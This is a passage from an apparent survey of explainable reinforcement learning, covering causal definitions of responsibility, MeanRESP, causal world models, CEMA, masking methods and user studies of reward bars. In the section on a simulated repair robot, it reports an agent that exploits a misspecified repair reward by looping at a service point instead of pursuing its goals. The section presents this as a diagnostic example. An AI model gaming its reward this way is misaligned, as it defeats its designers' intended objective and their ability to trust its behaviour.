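In the corridor example, suppose the contingency sets the slip penalty to zero. The robot still takes the long route, because the short one is worth only 3. Removing the disturbance penalty as well raises the short route's value to 8, and the robot switches, so the disturbance penalty is a weak cause. Swapping the two penalties in this argument shows that the slip penalty is also a weak cause. The last condition rules out contingencies that change the action by themselves, because a variable could otherwise be credited with that change.

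An *actual cause* is a weak cause with no unnecessary parts. In the original example, the slip penalty and the delivery reward together pass the test for a weak cause, but only because the slip penalty passes it alone, so the pair is not an actual cause.

Here, a cause is a variable's value. The robot takes the long route because the slip penalty is 20. A penalty of 16 would have had the same effect, but a penalty of 10 would not, so the existence of a penalty alone would not have been enough.

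### How responsible is each cause?

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, turned this yes-or-no definition into a matter of degree. If a cause needs a contingency of at least $n$ changes, its responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{1+n}.$$

When a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six voters could have changed the result alone and has a responsibility of 1. When the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch before any one voter could change the result, so each voter's responsibility is 1/6. In the corridor example, each penalty has a responsibility of 1/2. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) warns that these numbers don't behave like probabilities. They can't be read as shares of a total either, because in the 6–5 election they add up to 6.

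The reward difference explanation for the corridor would be shorter. Its bars are +5 for disturbance, +4 for damage and −3 for time. Disturbance alone outweighs the time disadvantage, so the minimal sufficient explanation would give it as the only critical reason for the long route. A designer who read this might remove the disturbance penalty, expecting quicker deliveries, and find that the robot still took the long route.

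Responsibility in this form ignores how far a value has to move. The MeanRESP algorithm, which Nashed and colleagues adapted from a method for explaining classifiers, takes that into account. It begins with no contingency and tries every other value of the candidate. If none of them changes the action, it tries contingencies of one change, then of two, and so on. At the first size $\beta$ that works, the score is

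$$\rho=\frac{\bar f_\beta}{1+\beta},$$

where $\bar f_\beta$ is the share of the candidate's possible values that change the action, averaged over all contingencies of that size. A contingency that changes the action by itself counts as zero. The journal article also describes a variant that adds up the scores for every size.

If a reward can change the action without any contingency, its score is simply the share of its possible values that would do so.

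### Reasons and causes in the robot's choice

Suppose the designers consider slip penalties of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40, and step costs of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. The robot would take the short route if the slip penalty were 0 or 10, so the penalty's score is 2/5, or 0.4. It would also take the short route if the step cost were 2, 3 or 4, which gives the step cost a score of 0.6.

The delivery reward scores 0 whatever values one allows. With the symbols used earlier ($c$ for the step cost, $p$ for the chance of a slip and $k$ for its penalty), the difference between the routes is

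$$Q_{\text{short}}-Q_{\text{long}}=3c-pk.$$

The delivery reward doesn't appear, so no contingency can make it matter either.

| Part of the reward | Which route does it favour? | Which values would change the choice? |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery, 10 | Neither | None |
| Step cost, 1 | Short | Above 1⅓ |
| Slip penalty, 20 | Long | Below 15 |

The delivery reward, the only positive number in the reward function, is thus not a cause of the choice, while the step cost is a cause even though it counts against the route the robot took. A reason for an action is something that favours it, whereas a cause is something that would have led to a different action had it been different. For example, someone might drive to work because petrol is cheap, although the price of petrol is a reason not to drive.

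An advantage can also be a reason without being a cause by itself. If a route scores 2 points more than the alternative, and one of those points comes from using fewer doors, the route would still score higher without the penalty for doors. Designers who want to change what the robot does need to know the causes. Someone judging whether the robot chose sensibly will probably want the reasons, and would find "it went the long way because the penalty for each step is small" a poor answer without them.

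The step cost's higher score means little, because the slip penalty's score depends on which values the designers allowed. If they allowed slip penalties up to 100, in steps of 10, only 2 of the 11 values would change the choice and the penalty's score would fall to 0.18. If they allowed nothing above 20, it would rise to 0.67. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* has a similar case, in which one voter controls 8 votes and another controls 3. The second voter has a responsibility of 1/2 if the first can split the 8 votes evenly, but can never make a difference if the first must cast them as a block.

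Even the result for delivery depends on representing the delivery reward as a single number in the model. If the model had a separate entry for each route, both entries would be causes. For example, lowering the long route's entry to 8 would make that route worth 3, and the robot would take the short route.

The result also depends on which actions are available. If the robot could also stay in the bay for a reward of 0, it would stay there if the delivery reward were 4, so the delivery reward would become a cause of taking the long route. Naming the short route as the foil wouldn't rule out staying put, because Nashed and colleagues encode such a question as "the agent takes this action and not that one", which is false whenever the agent doesn't take the first action. To ask only about the two routes, one has to leave staying put out of the model.

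Halpern and Pearl consider this dependence on the model an advantage because it leads people to argue about which model describes the situation better. That seems right, but a claim such as "the delivery reward did not cause this" is then incomplete without a list of the variables and options considered.

### A robot that would rather be repaired

Nashed and colleagues tried their method on a simulated robot in a small grid. The robot breaks down after a few steps unless it repairs itself at a service point. Breaking down or entering a hazardous cell gives a reward of −10, most other steps give −1, and four goals give 80, −50, −40 and 100. At one junction, the robot turns left, towards the goals that give 80 and −50, rather than right, which nearly always leads towards the −40 goal and has a 0.01 chance of leading towards the 100 goal.

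In Nashed and colleagues' scenario 5, a repair has a penalty of 1, like any other step. MeanRESP finds two causes among the rewards: the first goal's reward, with a score of 0.30, and the third goal's, with 0.55. The third goal is on the side the robot turned away from, but its reward scores higher because just over half of the values tried for it would have made turning right the better choice. The rewards for the second and fourth goals are not causes, but this depends on the limits of −100 and 100 that Nashed and colleagues set for every reward. The fourth goal's reward is already at the maximum, so the test can't raise it.

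Scenario 6 changes only the reward for a repair, which is now 2. The robot still turns left and the third goal's reward still scores 0.55, but the first goal's reward is no longer a cause. The robot now goes to the service point and repairs itself repeatedly, collecting 2 each time, and never visits the first goal. A designer who expected the 80 points to attract the robot would learn that they have no effect on its choice, and might then find the loop. Nashed and colleagues present this as an example of how the method can expose a badly specified objective.

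The evidence is indirect, though, because the reported causes include only goal rewards and not the repair reward, which the robot is now exploiting. This exploit would be easy to miss because the robot turns left in both scenarios, whether the reward for a repair is 2 or −1. Undoing the designer's mistake would therefore not change this action.

The example of the two fires raises the same problem. Suppose the first goal's reward is lowered far enough to make the robot in scenario 5 turn right. The robot then turns left if the repair reward is 2 and right if it is −1, so the repair reward meets the definition of a weak cause. The first goal's reward also meets it, with the change to the repair reward as the contingency. The finding that only the third goal's reward is a cause must therefore rest on the assumption that the repair reward stays fixed. Anyone using the method to look for exploited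 rewards should include every reward among the variables and allow contingencies.

At the same junction, the rewards also affect whether transition probabilities are causes. In another scenario, the first two goals both give a reward of 80, so it doesn't matter which one a left turn reaches, and the probabilities on the left are not a cause. The goals on the right give 70 and 100. Ignoring the small step penalties, turning right is better when the probability of reaching the fourth goal exceeds one third. Two thirds of the possible values are above that threshold, which matches the MeanRESP score of 0.66. When the first two goals again give 80 and −50, the probabilities on both sides are causes.

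### Where the test is exact, and what it costs

The method is exact for problems with a finite horizon, which end within a fixed number of steps. Nashed and colleagues prove that one can always redraw such a problem in layers by treating the same state at different times as different states. Rewards and probabilities are real numbers, so the user has to restrict each to a finite list of values, and the results are exact only for those values. For problems without a fixed end, the method gives an approximation, because Nashed and colleagues cut the graph off after a chosen number of steps and delete the arrows that don't lead towards the present.

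In the worst case, the test's running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. Three rewards with five possible values each make 125 versions of the delivery robot's problem, few enough to check easily. But a problem with 100 states and 4 actions can have 40,000 separate rewards, one for each combination of state, action and next state.

A few rules usually generate all of these rewards. For instance, a slip may carry the same penalty wherever the floor is wet, so one can vary that single number. This saves a lot of work and can keep the answer exact, but it also changes the question, as happened when the delivery reward had one entry instead of two.

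One can also sample changes at random instead of trying them all. Nashed and colleagues prove that everything the sampled version of MeanRESP returns is a weak cause, though it may miss some. The chance of missing a cause with score $\rho$ after $n$ independent samples is at most $(1-\rho)^n$. For a score of 0.30, that chance is below 3% after ten samples.

In timing tests on Lunar Lander, the exact version became much slower as the number of features and values grew, while sampling remained practical. However, those tests varied state features, so each sample only required running a fixed policy on a different input. Varying a reward requires solving the whole problem again for each sample.

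The answer also depends on how one defines a cause. Nashed and colleagues compared two versions of Halpern and Pearl's definition with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. Across four test environments, the lists of most important features differed by about 10 to 20% on average.

### Which methods can cite what

Nashed and colleagues compare their framework with seven earlier methods, including those of Khan and colleagues and of Juozapaitis and colleagues. Among the others, Elizalde and colleagues (2009) change state features and measure how much the value changes. Russell and Santos (2019) approximate the policy with decision trees. Bertram and Wei (2018) trace the sources of reward in deterministic problems, and Wang and colleagues (2016) tell users how likely various events are. Madumal and colleagues (2020) learn a causal model of how actions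 affect the environment.

| Method | State features | Rewards | Transitions | Future values | Causal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elizalde and colleagues | Yes | – | – | – | No |
| Russell and Santos | Yes | – | – | – | No |
| Khan and colleagues | – | Yes | – | – | No |
| Juozapaitis and colleagues | – | Yes | – | – | No |
| Bertram and Wei | – | Yes | – | – | No |
| Wang and colleagues | – | – | Yes | – | No |
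| Madumal and colleagues | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| MeanRESP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row of the table somewhat overstates what MeanRESP establishes. Its analysis of future values uses a heuristic to search for the most influential future states, and Nashed and colleagues say that this analysis isn't meant to meet the formal definition of a cause. The table also leaves out what each method needs. Juozapaitis and colleagues' agents learn their reward components from experience, without a model of the environment, while MeanRESP needs such a model to test a reward. Still, the 189 participants in a study of simulated driving preferred the causal explanations to three of the earlier kinds.

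### What the test needs

If the robot takes the short route and falls, someone may want to know how the run could have gone better. To find out, Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, keep the reward fixed and change the actions. Given a record of what happened, their method looks for a sequence of actions that differs from the original in at most a set number of steps and would have led to a better result. They tried it on data from cognitive behavioural therapy. For the fallen robot, changing one action gives the long route and a return of 5 instead of −12. That is useful advice, but the method uses the reward only to score the alternatives, so it doesn't test whether a different reward would have led to a different choice.

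To test whether a reward caused an action, an explainer needs the reward function and a way to solve the problem again after changing it. A solver can do this instantly for the delivery robot because the transition probabilities are known. A trained neural network has no readable slip penalty to edit, so a new agent must be trained for each reward being tested, which can take a lot of computation. The results are also harder to interpret because two training runs can produce different behaviour even with the same reward. If a single retrained agent takes the short route, that is only weak evidence that the penalty caused the original agent to take the long one.

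## How do causal models of the environment link actions to rewards?

Many useful actions earn no reward directly. In the strategy game StarCraft II, for example, an agent may get points only for destroying enemy units and buildings. It still builds supply depots, because depots allow a bigger army and a bigger army destroys more. A reward difference explanation would show that a depot raises the expected reward for destruction. Changing that reward and solving the problem again would show whether the reward caused the agent to build the depot. Neither method would show that the depot leads to reward by allowing a bigger army. Explaining that link requires a model of how the environment works.

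### Drawing the graph by hand

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020) built a causal model for a simplified version of StarCraft II with four actions and nine state variables. Their "action influence model" is a structural causal model in which each arrow belongs to an action. For instance, the numbers of supply depots and barracks affect the size of the army only when the agent trains a marine. Variables with no outgoing arrows, here the numbers of destroyed units and buildings, count as reward variables.

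A person draws the arrows, and regression estimates the equations from records of the agent's training. Each recorded step updates only the equations for the action the agent took.

To explain why the agent built a supply depot, the method follows the chain of arrows from that action to the reward variables. If the chain is long, it keeps only the two ends. For a "why not" question, it compares the chains for both actions and reports the differences. In Madumal and colleagues' example, the agent has one supply depot and a user asks why it isn't building barracks. According to the model, barracks would be the better choice in a state with three depots. The method therefore answers that the agent builds a depot to have more depots, because the goal is to destroy more units and buildings. This answer omits the army because its size is the same in both cases, so a beginner may well not see how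 depots help destroy buildings.

The method requires knowing which variables bring reward, but not how large any reward is. For the delivery robot, the graph would link the short route to slips and damage, and both routes to steps and time. The equations would give 0.2 slips on the short route and 5 steps on the other. If the penalty for a slip were 10 instead of 20, the graph and equations would stay the same, but the robot would take the short route. The graph shows which rewards a choice affects, but comparing their sizes requires the reward function.

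Another difficulty is that the equations describe the game, not the agent. As *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* points out, they give reasons an action would be a good idea, which may not be why the agent chose it. An agent that built depots by mistake would get the same justification. Madumal and colleagues checked their equations by using them to predict the agent's next action, assuming it takes whichever action has the biggest effect. With linear equations, the predictions were right 95% of the time in StarCraft but only 57% of the time for a simulated two-legged walker, whose continuous actions the method can't handle well.

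*Distal Explanations* therefore adds a decision tree that learns to imitate the agent. The tree has one leaf for each action, and the conditions on the way to a leaf serve as reasons for that action. The method keeps only the conditions that lie on the action's causal chain. In one example, the agent has three barracks and builds a supply depot. The tree would predict another barracks only if the agent had two or fewer, so the method gives the number of barracks as the reason for not building another. The tree predicted the agent's actions better than the equations in all six test environments. In Mountain Car, where a car with a weak engine has to get up a hill, accuracy rose from 70% to 89%, but in Lunar Lander it rose by less than 1 percentage point.

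The same work adds opportunity chains, in which one event enables a second and the second causes a third. Water from a storm may enable ice to form on a road the next day, and the ice then causes an accident. In StarCraft, training a marine enables an attack, and the attack destroys buildings. A recurrent neural network, which processes sequences, learns from past games which later action the current one is likely to enable. The explanation can then include the planned attack as well as the goal, which still comes from the graph that a person drew.

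### Learning the graph from data

Drawing a graph by hand requires an expert who already understands the environment. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023) instead learn the graph from recorded steps in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*. They add an arrow from a current variable to a variable at the next step if the two remain statistically dependent once all the other current variables are known. For example, there is no arrow from the weight of the robot's parcel to the robot's next position if the weight doesn't help predict that position once the robot's current position and action are known.

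A neural network then learns to predict each variable from the ones with arrows pointing to it, and gives each arrow a weight that depends on the action. To explain an action, the method simulates the most likely next few steps under the agent's policy, ignores arrows with small weights and traces every path from the action to a reward. The user supplies the reward function, split into parts, and can choose which parts to trace. If a part's formula is unknown, the method can learn to predict it from its recorded values.

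Yu and colleagues tried this on a StarCraft task that gives 1 point for each new marine. The learned chain showed why the agent builds supply depots. The agent needs a depot before it can build barracks, which produce marines, and the number of depots limits the number of marines. In Lunar Lander, the chain linked the engines to the craft's speed and rotation, and those to the rewards for moving closer to the pad and staying level.

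The method's accuracy was tested in a small environment with known causes and misleading correlations, where it got 99.3% of the dependencies right. A version that used only the network's weights, without the independence tests, got 90%. In StarCraft, such a version produced the false claim that the number of supply depots increases naturally with time.

A learned graph can also lack arrows that should be there. More workers bring in more money in StarCraft, but the graph had no arrow from workers to money, because the agent had rarely tried building more workers. In Lunar Lander, the method found nothing that affects whether the craft comes to rest. Yu and colleagues conclude that coming to rest isn't an important consideration for that agent, but this doesn't follow. A missing arrow may only mean that the agent has learned to avoid the situation that would reveal the effect, as with the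 delivery robot, whose log contains no slips.

*CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) presents the most recent method of this kind, designed for games in which one player moves many units at once. With so many simultaneous actions, it makes little sense to attach each arrow to a single action. Experts choose the features, such as the number of enemy barracks. For each pair of features, the method fits a model made of many small regression trees to predict how one feature will change given the other and all the rest. It then compares the predictions for two values of the possible cause, by default its average and one standard deviation above it. If at least 97.5% of the estimated effects have the same sign, the method adds an arrow.

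One example comes from MicroRTS, a small strategy game for research. The graph for one moment in a game linked the agent's barracks to its ranged units, and more ranged units to fewer enemy heavy units. A few steps later, a ranged unit from the new barracks destroyed an enemy heavy unit.

Zhang and colleagues tested the graphs by using them to predict the agent's actions:

| Task | Features | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
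|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 4 | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| PongDuel (two-player Pong) | 12 | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 80.3% | 86.0% |

The advantage is largest in the most complex task. These figures cover only the steps at which the graph had an arrow leading to the action. Building the MicroRTS graph took half a second, against 7 and 21 seconds for two standard algorithms based on independence tests. Yu and colleagues' method, which wasn't one of the two, also needs only one test for each pair of variables, so it may well be faster than those algorithms. In a small study with eight experienced players, all eight predictions made with the graphs were right, compared with four of eight made without them.

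However, CausalXRL's graphs in these experiments contain features and actions but no reward. The chain above ends with fewer enemy heavy units, and the reader has to assume that this outcome earns the agent reward. An expert could add the reward as a feature, since every recorded step contains it. Zhang and colleagues also caution that the graphs stand in for the agent's behaviour and do not describe its internal reasoning.

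### Simulating alternatives instead of drawing a graph

In traffic, which variables matter can change from one second to the next, so a fixed graph is hard to draw or learn. CEMA, the system for self-driving cars that Gyevnar and colleagues built, uses a simulator instead. It needs a model that can start from any moment and generate plausible continuations for all the vehicles. Suppose a passenger asks why the car changed lanes. CEMA then works as follows:

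1. It rolls the situation back to a moment before the lane change.
2. From there it simulates 100 continuations. In each one, the other vehicles get randomly drawn destinations and paths, and the car may or may not change lanes.
3. For each continuation, it records whether the lane change happened and what the car earned, as a list of reward components. The components are time to the destination, collisions, acceleration forwards and sideways, and reaching the goal.
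4. For the teleological explanation, it averages the lists separately for the continuations with and without the lane change and subtracts one average from the other. The component with the largest difference comes first.
5. For the mechanistic explanation, it describes the other vehicles in simple terms, such as "slows down" or "is slower than us". It then fits a classifier, a logistic regression, that predicts from these descriptions whether the car changes lanes. The descriptions with the largest weights count as the most important causes.

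For the mechanistic part, CEMA rolls back further, to before the car's previous action. It treats the periods before and after the start of the lane change separately because the same vehicle can have opposite effects at different times. In the lane-change scenario, the other vehicle first overtook the car and cut in, then slowed down to turn right. Averaging over the whole period could make the other vehicle's speed appear to have no effect.

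For the delivery robot, step 4 gives about the same differences as the reward difference explanation, −3 for time and +4 for damage, but CEMA finds them without learning Q-values. Its estimates are, however, subject to sampling error. If 50 of the 100 simulated runs take the short route, about 10 of them should include a slip. But there is a 19% chance of 7 or fewer slips, in which case the damage difference is at most 2.8 and CEMA would rank time above damage. In the driving scenarios, even small samples were enough to identify which actions of other vehicles mattered. Rare events with large penalties, such as the robot's slip, require larger samples.

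The comparison also requires runs in which the agent does something else. The trained robot always takes the long route, so a simulator that only followed its policy would give CEMA no other route to compare. The runs with and without the action should otherwise be alike. If the simulated car changed lanes mostly when traffic was slow, the difference in travel time would partly reflect the traffic.

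Gyevnar and colleagues tested CEMA in four scenarios for which experts had already written explanations, and it found the same causes as the experts. It still found them when the researchers added vehicles, up to 20 in the lane-change scenario, which gave the classifier 180 features to choose from. Participants in a later study rated CEMA's explanations at least as highly as ones that other people had written.

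CEMA needs the list of rewards to produce the teleological half of its explanations. In one scenario, the car turns at a junction without stopping to give way. Without the list, the classifier would still find that another vehicle had stopped, because it uses only the vehicles' movements. But CEMA could not add that the car turned to avoid the longer journey that stopping would have caused. If it had only the total reward, it could report that turning was better, but not in what respect.

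### Which parts of the state matter for the reward?

When the state is an image, there may be no named variables to put in a graph or a classifier. A common alternative is to map the pixels that influence the agent, but such maps can confuse cause and effect. *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows this in the Atari game Gopher, in which a farmer protects carrots by filling holes and hitting a gopher. A map of what influenced the agent's Q-value for filling holes highlighted the scoreboard, which changes because of the reward but doesn't cause it.

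Their own method learns a separate mask for each reward component, which hides everything in the state that the component doesn't depend on. Training pushes the masks towards three properties:

- **Sufficiency:** what remains visible is enough to predict the reward.
- **Sparsity:** as little as possible remains visible.
- **Orthogonality:** the masks for different components share as little information as possible.

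The researchers also have to point out some irrelevant parts of the image, such as the scoreboard, so that the network can learn to ignore them.

One version, R-Mask, needs only the total reward at each step and the number of components, and it learns components that must add up to the total. In Gopher, the masks picked out the farmer and the gopher, and the agent chose the same action from the masked image as from the full one 85% of the time. Agreement was only 66% in Ms. Pac-Man, where the rewards depend on each other because Pac-Man can eat ghosts only after eating an energy pill. Dropping the requirements for sparsity and orthogonality raised agreement to 88%, but the resulting masks left about 93% of the state visible, so they explained little.

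R-Mask only partly solves the problem that a total reward can be split in many ways. Lu and colleagues had to check by hand which learned component stood for the gopher. Because the network that predicts each component also receives the action as an input, a bonus for the robot's long route could still move from "damage" to "time" without changing the total or either mask. The other version, Q-Mask, avoids this because it uses the true components. It learns a Q-value for each one from the masked state. Q-Mask matched the known causes better in a small test environment, but its masks in Gopher were less distinct than R-Mask's.

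Even with a single reward, an explanation can identify which parts of an image the agent needs to earn it. In *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) look for the parts that preserve the agent's reward, whereas most methods look for those that preserve its action. Steering left by 0.12 or by 0.15 may avoid a collision equally well, so an explanation of how the agent avoids it needn't account for the difference.

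Their method shows the agent a masked image, lets it act, and compares the reward with what the agent would have earned from the full image. The method doesn't use the reward formula, but it needs the rewards for two different actions taken from exactly the same state, which usually requires a resettable simulator. Since one can't differentiate through the environment, a second round of reinforcement learning trains the mask, with a penalty for every visible pixel.

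In the driving simulator Duckietown, the reward favours speed and driving on the right side of the lane. The map made by matching actions highlighted the left white line, the yellow centre line and the right white line. The map made by matching rewards highlighted mainly the right white line. When Yang and colleagues removed the lines one at a time, the agent drove about as well without the yellow line, slightly worse without the left one and much worse without the right one. This supports the map made by matching rewards.

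They call the yellow line redundant, but it affected exactly how the agent steered. Removing it changed the actions more, and adding two extra yellow lines made the actions easier to match. They accept that matching actions is better for predicting what the agent will do. Someone looking for faults might also want to know that the agent reacts to a line it doesn't need. The two approaches performed similarly on three Atari games. In Enduro, for example, agents that saw only the masked images scored 2802 with reward matching and 2755 with action matching.

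Matching one reward at a time can fail when rewards are rare. In a game that gives a reward only at the end, almost every action gets a reward of zero, so an entirely black image would match perfectly. Yang and colleagues also describe a version that compares rewards over several steps. With ten steps, the highlighted areas in Duckietown moved further up the road.

### Nudging the actions and watching the total

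The methods so far explain what an agent does in a particular situation. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, ask why whole episodes go well or badly. They run a trained agent many times, add a small random shift to every action and record the total reward $Y$. The method then looks for a single summary $Z$ of the states and actions in an episode such that

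$$Y=\alpha Z+\text{noise},$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the effect. A second function gives the change in $Z$ that a set of shifts should produce. Training adjusts both functions until the simple model responds to the shifts in nearly the same way as the real system. Because the researchers choose the shifts at random, a link between a shift and the total reward can't come from some hidden common cause.

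The method keeps $Z$ readable by making it a sum of separate contributions from each variable at each time, which can be drawn as heat maps. Kekić and colleagues prove that if a summary fits exactly, it is the only one that does, apart from changes in scale and an added constant. The proof covers systems in which noise and shifts are added to each variable, and it doesn't guarantee that an exact summary exists.

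They first checked that the method finds the right summary in artificial systems where that summary is known. They then tried it on agents that swing a pendulum upright and balance it. One agent earned more when it swung the pendulum clockwise than anticlockwise, although the task is symmetrical. For another, the maps showed that more torque in the negative direction late in the episode would raise the reward. Recordings confirmed the fault, showing that the agent often let the pendulum tip over at the top and then swung it through a full circle to recover.

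The second task was table tennis with a simulated robot arm. The arm received more reward when it swung back before the ball arrived and forward as the ball came, and less when it swung forward too early. The maps also showed that balls near the outer edge of the table, or bouncing close to the net, were harder to return. The positions of 400 missed balls were consistent with this pattern.

These findings are useful and require very little access to the reward, only one total per episode. But the pendulum's reward penalises distance from upright, speed and torque, and the total doesn't show which of these made the anticlockwise swings worse. Small shifts also show only what happens near the agent's usual behaviour. For example, slightly changing the delivery robot's steering on the long route would never take it onto the wet floor. For choices between separate options, such as the two routes,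 Kekić and colleagues suggest shifting the numbers from which the policy draws its action, but they haven't tested this.

The methods' exact requirements are as follows:

| Method | Reward access | Causal graph | Other needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action influence model | Which variables bring reward | Drawn by hand | Training records |
| Opportunity chains | Which variables bring reward | Drawn by hand | Records of states and actions |
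| Causal world model | The function, in parts, or recorded values of unknown parts | Learned | Named variables, varied records, the policy |
| CEMA, teleological half | Labelled components for each simulated run | None | A simulator |
| CEMA, mechanistic half | None | None | A simulator, named features |
| R-Mask | Total at each step | None to draw | The number of components, training alongside the agent |
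| Q-Mask | Value of each component at each step | None to draw | Training alongside the agent |
| Reward-matching masks | Values for two actions from the same state | None | An environment one can reset |
| Causal reduction | Total for each episode | None to draw | Many runs with shifted actions |
| CausalXRL | None in its experiments | Learned | Features chosen by experts, recorded games |

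## Do people understand agents better when they see the rewards?

In most experiments, people who saw an agent's rewards became better at describing how it works or what it prioritises. They did not become consistently better at predicting its next move, and they seldom felt more satisfied or confident than people who hadn't seen the rewards.

Predicting what an agent will do and understanding why it does it are separate skills. Someone watching the delivery robot might notice that it always goes the long way and predict every trip correctly without knowing why. Someone else might know that the robot accepts a slower trip to avoid damage, but be unable to predict what it would do if the floor were half dry.

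### Describing how an agent works

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom studied computer science or had taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decision points, the agent chose one of the map's four quarters and attacked whatever stood there. It gained points for harming enemies and lost points for harm to itself or its friends.

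One of the four groups saw only the game. Another also saw reward bars, with six components for each possible attack. A third saw saliency maps instead of bars, which highlight the objects that most affected the agent's values. The fourth saw both bars and maps. At the end, everyone described the agent's method in writing. The researchers scored the descriptions against four basic ideas, worth 25% each, with small additions for subtler points and small deductions for errors.

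People who saw bars, with or without maps, scored higher than people who didn't (p = .0123). If the bars had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise about 1.2% of the time. The same comparison for maps was not significant at the usual .05 threshold (p = .0858). But when Anderson and colleagues compared individual groups with the one that saw only the game, only the group with both bars and maps did significantly better (p = .005). Because the result for bars includes people who also had maps, how much bars help on their own is uncertain.

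One of the four basic ideas was that the agent tries to maximise its score. Of the 46 people who wrote this, 36 had seen the bars. However, the tutorial introduced the bars as the AI's prediction of its future score, which comes close to stating this idea.

A more convincing finding is that all 8 people who pointed out a flaw in the agent's values had seen the bars. The flaw, which Anderson and colleagues call paranoia, was that the values included large penalties for attacking friends, even for actions that attacked enemies. After training, the agent seemed to attack friends only when it had no other target. The learning rule, drSARSA, caused this flaw and the same error in the delivery robot's value for damage. If about half the participants saw bars and the bars made no difference, all 8 would have seen them about once in 250 times. Still, about 50 other people saw the bars and didn't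 mention the flaw.

The maps seemed to help in another way, by helping people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die. Of the 15 people who noticed this, 10 had seen maps. This could easily be chance, because a split at least this favourable to the maps would occur about 15% of the time if they made no difference.

### Predicting the next move

The same participants predicted each attack before they saw the explanation for it. No group improved over the 14 decisions, and the best-performing group changed from one decision to the next.

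At four of the decisions, at least 75% of the people who saw only the game were right, so explanations could help little. At two others, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and no group did better than guessing. Everyone who had only the bars got one of these wrong. Anderson and colleagues think the agent's own health decided its choice there and that people needed the maps to see how much it mattered. The bars may have helped people predict that the agent would attack an enemy fort instead of rescuing a friend from a tank, since about 13 of the 19 who predicted this had seen them.

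At three decisions, the people with both bars and maps did worst and the people with neither did best. At one of them, the simple rule "attack the enemy with the least health" gave the right answer, but some people with more information tried to use all of it. The group with both bars and maps also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

Madumal and colleagues got a clearer result with their causal chains from actions to reward variables. They divided 120 people into four equal groups. Each participant studied five clips of an agent playing StarCraft II, then predicted the agent's next action in eight new clips. A correct answer earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1.

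| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal chain | 10.90 |
| Causal chain with more detailed actions | 10.20 |
| A relevant variable that the action is likely to increase | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Answering "I don't know" every time would have earned 8 points, so the people without explanations had learned very little. The simpler causal chains were significantly better than no explanation (p = .006) and than explanations that named a relevant variable (p = .034). The relevant-variable explanations, which used a sentence template from Khan and colleagues, were not significantly better than no explanation.

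Causal chains improved prediction, but reward bars did not. Although the tasks differed a lot, one likely reason is that a chain such as "depots allow a bigger army, which destroys more buildings" also applies to later situations. In half of the eight clips, participants could use a chain they had already seen. Reward bars give the values for one situation, and a viewer has to work out how they would change in the next. For the delivery robot, a chart showing +4 for damage and −3 for time does not show how the +4 depends on the wetness of the floor.

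Asking people to predict the agent's next action is also an awkward way to test reward bars. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that such tests rule out any explanation that includes that action. Bars for all the available actions reveal it, because the agent takes the action with the highest total. Researchers therefore have to hide the bars until people have answered, so the test measures only what people remember from earlier bars.

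### Naming an agent's priorities

Reward bars help people most when researchers ask what the agent prioritises. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) ran two online experiments, one using simulated motorway driving with 127 people and the other using the game Ms. Pac-Man with 159. For each experiment, they trained several agents with different rewards. Participants looked at every pair of reward components, such as speed and changing lanes, and said which one the agent prioritised or whether it was indifferent.

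Septon and colleagues showed some participants short videos of the agent and others still images with reward bars. They also varied which moments people saw, choosing some at random and others with HIGHLIGHTS, a method that picks moments when the agent's choice matters most.

The groups with bars gave more correct answers in both experiments. The four comparisons between a group with bars and one without had p-values between .014 and .018 in the driving task and below .001 in Pac-Man. Choosing important moments helped people without bars in Pac-Man but not in the driving task, and it did not significantly improve overall results for people with bars.

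Close priorities remained difficult. One driving agent received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. The share of people who correctly put speed first was:

| Moments shown | Videos only | Images with reward bars |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 18% | 44% |
| Chosen by importance | 26% | 55% |

Guessing among three possible answers would be right about 33% of the time. The people who watched videos may have done worse than chance because a lane change is easier to see than a change of speed. For the Pac-Man agent that slightly preferred blue ghosts to ordinary pills, no group got above 31%, even with bars.

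The bars are better evidence of what the agents prioritised than of what would happen next. The agents chose their actions by adding up the values in the bars, so the bars correctly showed what went into each choice. But the agents learned with HRA, so the bars may include reward that the agents will never collect.

It also matters how the researchers decided which answers were correct, because the largest reward may not be the agent's priority. In Pac-Man, the reward is 1 for an ordinary pill, 5 for a power pill and 20 to 160 for a ghost. An agent trained on these rewards concentrates on ordinary pills because there are so many of them. Someone who read only the reward function would probably wrongly name ghosts as its priority. The delivery robot shows a milder version of this problem. The penalty for a slip is 20 times the penalty for a step, but in the choice between routes, damage accounts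 for only 4 points and time for 3.

Septon and colleagues therefore identified the Pac-Man agents' preferences by watching their Q-values and actions over several full games. The participants with bars saw Q-values too, so they had some of the evidence used to determine the correct answers. This may partly explain why the bars helped so much in Pac-Man. The driving results are less affected by this problem, because the agents' priorities there followed the sizes of their rewards.

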